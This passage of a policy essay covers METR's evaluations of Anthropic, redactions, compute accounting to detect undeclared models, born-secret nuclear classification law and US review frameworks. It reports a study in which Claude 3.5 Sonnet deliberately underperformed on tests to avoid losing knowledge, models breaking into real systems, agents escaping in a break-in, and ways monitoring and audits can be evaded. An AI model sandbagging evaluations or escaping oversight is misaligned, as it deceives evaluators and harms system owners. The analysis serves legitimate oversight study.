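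The report is much less useful for measuring concentration. METR had seen all four companies' best models, so it was unusually well placed to say which company was ahead, but it tried not to invite such comparisons.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

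An evaluator doesn't always have to run a model to learn something important about it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. To measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR needed a series of scores and dates. One of the most useful dates was the day a model became available to most employees, because it let METR place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

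Access to the scores of unreleased models made it look more likely that the recent speed-up would last, but didn't show precisely how large it was. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks.

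METR also saw that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that its estimate was so close to two, the figure in its own safety threshold.

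Requests from evaluators can lead a company to correct its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

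### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report shows how an evaluator can accept a company's conclusion but reject much of the argument for it. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, mainly because they judged that the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

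They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have come away with too favourable a view.

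If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause harm, the case for their safety will weaken with each stronger model. That case also depends on someone correctly measuring the capability of unreleased models.

A critical review can lead a company to change what it publishes. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account.

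### Who controls what the public sees

METR worked under different terms each time:

| | Frontier Risk Report | October review | Autumn study at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR examined | Models and private information from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and interviews |
| What the company could do | Withhold its own private information | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact any private information |
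| What it withheld | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

An evaluator who sees more secrets has more that the company will want to remove. Anthropic redacted the most from the study for which METR had the deepest access, and nothing from the October review, even though it had the most power over that review. Under the terms of the autumn study, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

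Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

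### Goodwill, timing and tests that models recognise

All this access depends on the companies' consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that many METR staff would not meet the independence rules for accountants.

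METR doesn't need the companies' money, which answers part of this objection. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But METR needs the companies' cooperation. In the Frontier Risk Report, it admitted that it had set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The lack of authority matters most if the evaluator is meant to stop a company from doing something dangerous. To measure capability, an evaluator needs only access and the freedom to publish, but a company can withdraw access just when the results become embarrassing.

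The company also largely controls which model an evaluator sees, and when. METR asked for the most capable internal models, but in a voluntary arrangement it can't easily prove that it got them. Evaluations tied to a release have a worse problem, because they miss models that stay internal. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, but such a test would miss a model like Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

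Results also go out of date quickly. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed. OpenAI had recently been releasing a new leading model every 52 days on average, so the report could easily have been one model behind when it appeared.

A test may also understate what a model can do if the model recognises the test and has a reason to do badly. In December 2024 Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of multiplication problems. The model got 99% right when it had an incentive to do well, but 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's raw reasoning. Those who work inside the company can also compare test results with the model's everyday work. If a model did badly on programming tests but wrote most of the company's code, they would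 know something was wrong with the tests.

Giving evaluators more access also creates a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

### Regular reports, audit rights and resident examiners

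METR's answer to the timing problem is to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release anything. The Frontier Risk Report was a pilot for this, and METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A fixed schedule would stop a company from choosing a convenient time to be assessed. The company could still delay a new model until the evaluators had left, but short-notice visits would make that harder.

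A legal right to audit would deal with companies refusing evaluators' requests. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but auditors would also need the right to see every internal model and to report when a company refuses a request.

Another option is to keep examiners inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. American regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, which can't legally refuse to show them the books. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have an office there and can enter almost any part of the plant without notice. They normally have to leave the plant within seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

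METR's team has desks at Anthropic but lacks the legal powers of a government regulator, so Gyges's comparison between the two is fair. However, a law could give evaluators those powers.

The two precedents differ in how much the public learns. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, while bank examiners' findings are confidential by law. Examiners also don't always act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, none of which its depositors had seen. Under confidentiality rules like those in banking, an AI examiner might know exactly how capable a company's best model was, while the public knew no more than before.

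### Checking for a model that nobody has mentioned

An evaluator who has tested every model on a company's list still has to find out whether the list is complete. One way is to compare the company's computing records with the models it has declared, much as an auditor compares bank statements with receipts:

unexplained compute = total chip-hours − chip-hours used by declared work − idle chip-hours

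Suppose a company has chips equivalent to one million Nvidia H100s. Over 90 days they provide 2.16 billion chip-hours. The evaluator subtracts idle time and the hours spent on customers, experiments, internal use and training declared models, and cannot account for 3% of the total, or 65 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, that would be enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

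The missing compute would be less than 3% of the earlier estimate for a 90-day run using all of Colossus 2, so the evaluator could rule out a secret run on that scale. But the missing compute would still exceed the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. It might also be enough to make a declared model much stronger through further training, which can take far less compute than training one from scratch.

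A company could also hide the work by mislabelling it as customer use or small experiments, so the evaluator would need to inspect some of the jobs. If 3% of chip-hours belonged to a mislabelled project, a random sample of 100 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that project. The evaluator would still have to recognise that it was mislabelled. For a training job, the evaluator could take a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on the same data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the match won't be exact and the evaluator has to decide how much difference to allow.

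Records kept by other people would make forgery harder. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its suppliers know how many chip-hours it bought. Google owns a huge number of chips, so an evaluator there would have to rely more on electricity readings and purchase records. Logs of internal use are another check. If evaluators had the same tools as employees, a company would find it hard to hide a model that thousands of employees used, but much easier to hide one that only a dozen people could open.

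An evaluator could do the basic accounting now, using logs that companies already keep. METR has seen some of the necessary data at Anthropic, enough to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the company's recent speed-up. That is far less than an evaluator would need to account for every chip-hour, and Anthropic says it can't publicly share information about compute and training.

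Methods that would work against a dishonest company are much less mature. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a company's account of the run. Researchers have since tested ways to verify training records on small language models, but a frontier run uses far more chips and data. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which would withstand deliberate deception, and recommended starting with the lower levels. METR said the practices in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

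## The case for state secrecy, and the born-secret doctrine

An evaluator who could inspect every model and account for every chip-hour would still have to decide what to tell the public. Supporters of state secrecy think evaluators should tell the public nothing about some capabilities. They argue that the government needs to know what the strongest models can do because it has to defend the country against them, but that almost everyone else should not know, because a good description of a dangerous capability helps people copy or steal it.

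The best historical example in favour of secrecy is the decision by American physicists to hold back fission papers in 1940. One of those papers showed that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

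A report on an AI model could contain facts just as useful. If it described how a model had broken into one kind of industrial control system, attackers would learn that the attack was possible and which model to steal, perhaps before anyone had fixed the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently reasoned this way on 5 December, when they announced their discoveries in cryptography without naming the algorithms. Test questions may need protection too, because a realistic hacking benchmark is partly a collection of attack methods, and because publishing it would let developers train models on the answers.

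The argument is most convincing for details that would help someone repeat what a model has done. A rough account of the model's capability gives away much less, though it can still alert a rival. Hiding the fact of progress can also backfire. The silence that kept German scientists from learning about graphite also helped convince Flyorov that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### What officials can classify

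In the United States, information normally becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets the general rules, allows an authorised official to do this only after concluding that disclosure could damage national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done for it. Officials label information "Confidential" if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

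The ownership rule excludes most of what AI companies know from classification. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) can classify a model's score on a test they run, but the result of a similar test run by a company's own staff belongs to the company, which can publish it or show it to METR. A company that does classified work for the government has less freedom to share information, but only information from that work.

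### Secret from the moment it exists

After the war, Congress wanted stronger protection for nuclear information. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have restricted technical information but left basic science free. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying made them more cautious. The final act, which became law in August 1946, instead created a broad category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power.

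Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it, without an official having to classify it. Quist explains that officials have power only to release it. The rule applies no matter who produced the information, so a physicist working alone at home could discover something about bomb design and, without a security clearance, have no right to keep the notes.

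The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this doctrine, known as "born secret" or "born classified", but made it easier to release information, because Congress wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. The 1946 act had allowed officials to declassify data only if publication would not harm national security at all. The 1954 act allows them to do so if publication poses no "undue risk".

The Energy Department has also softened the doctrine in practice. Under its 1998 regulations, the energy secretary or deputy secretary must personally decide, in writing, that privately produced information is Restricted Data. An official therefore has to act, although in theory the official is only recognising that the information was already secret.

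### United States v. The Progressive

According to Quist, the government has gone to court only once to force a private party to keep Restricted Data secret. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He explained it in an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. When a draft reached the Energy Department, officials offered to help rewrite the parts they considered secret. The editors refused, and the government sued.

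The government conceded that the science in the article was publicly available, but argued that the danger lay in combining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (Zhang and Henderson, *AI "Born Secret"?*). On 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction barring publication until the court could hear the full case. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that would fail.

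Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated Morland's article differently partly because the Atomic Energy Act expressly lets the government ask for an injunction. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe its rights, while wrongly letting it publish might result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

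That reasoning can justify suppressing almost anything. Suppose a nuclear war would be a billion times as bad as censoring one article, and the article has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a war. The expected harm from publishing would be a thousand times the harm from censoring, even though publication would almost certainly do no damage. The result depends on a tiny probability that no judge can measure.

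The case ended without a final ruling. On 16 September another Wisconsin paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much the same information. The government dropped its suit the next day, while an appeal was pending, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. By suing, the government had let foreign weapons designers know that Morland was at least partly right.

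### Private inventions and patents

The government usually hasn't needed to sue, because people did what it asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and they did.

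Formal classification of a private invention is rarer. In June 2001 the energy secretary declared some privately produced information about SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes, to be Restricted Data. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first called the case unique, then issued a correction. One classification official knew of at least one other case, which involved a different laser method. A former official remembered another, involving fusion technology that KMS Fusion had developed in the early 1970s.

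Officials can't control an invention they don't know about, so in 1972 the commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had been shown to work.

The government can also find inventions through patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review applications, and the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication might harm national security. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. An AI company could avoid them by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

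### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

People who connect AI with the born-secret doctrine may mean that the Atomic Energy Act already covers some of what models produce, that Congress could pass a similar law for AI research, or that Congress should pass one. These claims need separate arguments.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the existing act probably applies to a model's answers about nuclear weapons. If a model gave a user instructions for building a bomb, its developer might be liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had pieced the instructions together from public sources, as Morland did. The weights themselves might be Restricted Data if people could extract the information from them. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because their developers can't reliably filter what users get out of them. For a closed model with good filters, perhaps only the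 answers would count as Restricted Data.

To convict someone under the act, prosecutors must show that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe that someone would use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson think this standard may be easy to meet. Warren found it met largely because the article was dangerous, and AI developers have publicly warned that their models might help people make weapons. But his ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. The argument is also stronger for an answer that reproduces a design the government already keeps secret than for a new design, which the energy secretary would have to assess personally.

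The act makes a model's ability to design nuclear weapons particularly hard for outsiders to measure. An evaluator without a clearance who asked a model for a bomb design couldn't tell whether the answer was correct. If it was, the evaluator might not be legally allowed to keep it or show it to a colleague. Anthropic has dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, whose staff can judge the answers. But the act covers only nuclear information, so it doesn't stop anyone from reporting how well a model writes software or how much it speeds up research.

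### Extending the doctrine to AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a law that would let agencies classify AI research even if private researchers did it. They compare chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Congress would have to pass the law, because courts are unlikely to let agencies claim such an important power without its clear permission.

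The main legal obstacle would be the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms because engineers write, read and discuss them. They don't expect courts to protect a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules on publishing an encryption program he had written, and a federal court agreed that the rules restricted his speech. The case never produced a binding precedent, so the First Amendment status of software remains unsettled.

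An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. To defend one, the government has to show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show that for working instructions for shutting down a power grid, but probably not for a paper on how to make training 20% more efficient, because any harm would come only after someone had spent months and a lot of money applying the idea.

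A ban on publishing test scores would be harder still to defend, since nobody can build anything from a score. The government could more easily get companies to agree not to publish scores by offering them something in return, such as a contract or access to classified test results. Mark and Scher's case is therefore plausible for a narrow law about dangerous methods, but it offers little support for a general rule that would hide how capable models are.

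### Whether Congress should extend it

Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy, though they don't argue for prioritising it over others. They point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there is no widely publicised case of a terrorist group or other private organisation getting one. They allow that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this. Countries also need large industrial plants to make the material for a bomb, so a leaked design alone is of limited use. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, but many companies already own or rent them for ordinary business.

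AI secrets would probably last much less time than nuclear secrets did. American scientists found the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and no good public explanation appeared until 1979. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best released closed models. Secrecy would lengthen that lag by leaving rivals with no released model to copy. But Chinese developers also do their own research, which an American law couldn't stop. Even Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach, given that a Princeton undergraduate designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. They suggest that governments might do better to intervene at later steps.

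Secrecy can also make dangerous work more dangerous. The Manhattan Project's security rules limited people to the information they needed for their own jobs, and Quist repeats an allegation that this brought a plant at Oak Ridge close to an accidental chain reaction. AI developers have similar reasons to learn from one another's accidents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, the public had a 37-page report from OpenAI and an independent analysis. Under a broad born-secret law, OpenAI might have needed official permission to explain how its agents got out.

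Such a law would also conflict with other duties to disclose. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, the kind of fact a law on AI capabilities might make secret. The Atomic Energy Act bars the exchange of Restricted Data with other countries except under special agreements. If Congress copied that rule, an American company could not send detailed test results to the EU's AI Office without such an agreement. Congress could make exceptions for investors and allies, but the secret would then be much harder to keep.

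These drawbacks might be acceptable for keeping secret a recipe that would let a small group kill thousands of people, but they are hard to justify for information about which company has the strongest model or how quickly its models are improving.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

American officials have so far adopted a much narrower policy. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capability. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do on them to count as a covered frontier model. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the public doesn't know the tests or the threshold.

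The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that had transformed its company's research but was unremarkable at hacking. An official who had read every classified result might still be wrong about which company was ahead.

The same section of the order provides for the voluntary review framework, which developers can also use to ask whether a model still under development qualifies. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, and that some in the industry wanted 14. At OpenAI's recent pace, a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained the company's best.

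Some critics doubt that the agencies can do this work well. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies jointly responsible for setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

### The June 2026 export controls

The order rules out using its section on model reviews to create a compulsory licence. On 12 June, however, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used a different power, export controls, to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive, which led to the suspension of both models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used export controls to control access to an AI model.

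American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is how the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) adds that around the same time, at the government's request and without any public order, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

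The controls restricted who could use Anthropic's models but didn't make facts about them secret. Americans who had already tested the models could still publish their findings. But for 18 days the government had in effect withdrawn two released models, and most outsiders couldn't run new tests on them.

The episode also makes the later reviews look less voluntary. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had already called the order "voluntary in form". A developer thinking of refusing a review now knows how quickly the government can act against a product, even if no official mentions it.

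### The unpublished review framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

Some of the framework's terms have become public anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, even though the releases that most worry Washington, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are open-weight.

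Under one reported term, a developer would have to keep its model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access while the government reviews it. This could interrupt a company's own use of its best model for up to 30 days. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, so employees might have used a model for months before the review began.

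In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and argues that the largest companies benefit because they have read it and others have not. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told Nolan's readers that oversight should happen where people can see and question it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models and published some of its findings.

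Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participants, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. In mid-September the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

On 30 October the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They included the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the government cited the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Either the official who called the framework unclassified in August was wrong, or someone classified it later. The general rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has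 requested it, but only at a senior official's direction.

The government had to list the 28 records it was withholding. Nearly all are emails, and officials used the records to tell AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were already approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. That fits the partial return of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's restricted launch. Outsiders can infer that the government was treating at least one model as covered, but they can't tell how many covered models there were or how capable they were.

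The government said it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether this or any of the government's other reasons was valid.

### Why this is not born-secret classification

None of these measures makes information about an AI model secret from the moment it exists:

| | How the restriction begins | Effect on a company's own test results |
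|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The information comes into existence | Secret if they contain nuclear Restricted Data |
| NSA benchmark | Officials classify the government's tests and threshold | None |
| Review framework | Officials withhold a government document | None known, but the terms are unpublished |
| June export controls | The Commerce Department issues a directive | No general ban on publishing them |

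A company that tests an unreleased model's hacking ability can still publish the score if this reveals no classified information. The framework may contain a promise not to publish, but the company would then be bound by its own agreement. Morland, by contrast, had made no such agreement and had no access to classified documents, yet a court stopped him from publishing.

The difference could shrink without any new law. If companies relied more on the NSA to test their models, more of the best evidence about those models would belong to the government, and officials could classify it.

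### Who would still know

The public already can't compare a company's claims with the NSA's results, and it lost another check when officials told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. A born-secret rule for AI could also hide the companies' own scores, much of what insiders tell journalists, and details in filings such as Anthropic's. Investors would have to fund companies that couldn't lawfully describe their models.

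Under state secrecy, independent evaluators would probably need official permission to publish and security clearances, which the government normally gives only to citizens. METR might still learn a lot inside a company, but outsiders could learn even less than they did from METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Today evaluators can publish their own findings, though they can't find out whether the government's review tests for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

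California's officials have no automatic right to federal secrets, and foreign regulators have an even weaker claim. Members of Congress can receive classified information, but they often depend on the agencies to tell them it exists. Foreign intelligence services might lose the least access because, like the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, they don't rely on lawful disclosure.

Under a born-secret law, each company would still know its own models, but only the federal government could lawfully compare them all. The government might then be able to estimate how concentrated frontier capability was, though nobody else could check the estimate. But companies don't have to submit anything under the current framework, and even the Atomic Energy Commission had to ask inventors to come forward. Unless the law also required companies to report, it would leave the government no better informed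 than it is now and everyone else worse off.

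## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

The further ahead unreleased models are, the more outsiders miss by seeing only released ones. If the lead is a few weeks, tests of released models give a nearly correct picture of frontier capability, but if it is a year, governments are preparing for models much weaker than those the companies already have. People who trust competition to make companies release their models expect a short lead, while many who want inspections or reporting laws fear a long one.

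### Gaps between first use and release

The most solid evidence comes from a few models for which outsiders know roughly when the company had them working and when everyone else could use them.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | First public news | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | November 2023, as "Q*" | November 2023 (leak) | September 2024 | About 10 months |
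| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Not by 28 August 2025 | More than 40 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Late February or early March 2026 | 26 March 2026 (leak), then an announcement in April | Early June 2026, as Fable 5 | Just over 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July or August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned | Still open |

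Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the dates for o1. The ten months probably overstate o1's lead, because Q* was an early version of the method and OpenAI still had to turn it into a product. The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos when Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Anthropic blamed the exposure on "human error". According to Buck, Anthropic published Mythos's test results about a month after its staff started using the model.

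The length of these gaps depends on which stage of development they are measured from. A company first puts a model through a long stage called pretraining, then trains it further to follow instructions and do useful work. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model codenamed "Spud" had finished pretraining by late March 2026, but a model at that stage still needs this further training. Staff may start using a model before its training ends, however. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

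It can be just as hard to say when a gap closes, because the released version may be weaker. The o3 that OpenAI began selling in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had shown in December. The December version had scored 75.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning, while the version on sale scored 53% at its medium setting. Part of the difference arose because the December version used much more computing power on each puzzle. According to the America First Policy Institute, Fable 5 was also a reduced version of Mythos, weaker at hacking, biology and AI research.

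A rival can also release a comparable model before the company releases its own. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, to earn a gold medal. In August, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reported that OpenAI would not release the model for months. On 27 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, that it said had reached the same standard on the same problems. The public therefore waited at most 131 days for a comparable model. DeepSeek's test was somewhat easier to pass, though, because solutions had been public since the summer.

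### Model 4's score

METR's autumn study allows a more direct estimate because it includes scores for models Anthropic had not released. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), says that METR's appendix lists four of them, including one from 2022. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's best released models at the time, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5. Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's public index in October, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the best released model from any company.

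To convert this gap into months, one needs to know how fast scores were rising. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Then:

lead = (178.6 − 174.5) ÷ 29 × 12 ≈ 1.7 months

Depending on the method, METR estimates a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would imply a lead of about one to three months. This is the best available measurement of a hidden lead, but it covers one company in one month. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.2 in November may have closed some or all of the gap.

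The index may also understate the gap. Most of its tests have clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to messier work. The tests are becoming too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

Leaving out internal models can also distort the trend. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend given the scores of the newer internal models.

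Model 2's lead is harder to estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5. But METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed Model 2. An internal model's lead can therefore last only a few weeks, even if the model stays unreleased indefinitely, because the company keeps improving the models it sells.

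### Two guesses of about two months

The most specific published estimate comes from the America First Policy Institute, which wrote that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The institute doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, but it does say why a delay is normal. Engineers need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at the tasks customers care about. The institute's only dated example is o3, which is from an earlier period and had a delay twice as long. The estimate is plausible, but it deserves little weight without a stated method.

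Buck gives a similar median guess, 2.5 months, but to a different question. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a frontier AI company and a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know some months from now. The guess is how far ahead the crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as the job for making AI go well. AI company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers, though nobody has surveyed them properly.

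Buck thought much of the value of the job would come from learning how companies train their models to be safe and how trustworthy their managers are. Buck ranked early knowledge of capabilities second, and thought that by then employees got it not much sooner than outsiders because competition had shortened the delay before release. Buck may therefore have believed the capability lead was shorter than 2.5 months, so the essay can't be used to confirm the institute's figure.

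Buck expected the employees' advantage to shrink at first, then grow if one company's models started speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its models. The institute also expected the gap to widen, because companies had begun giving new models to selected partners before releasing them to the public.

### Proofs and broken codes

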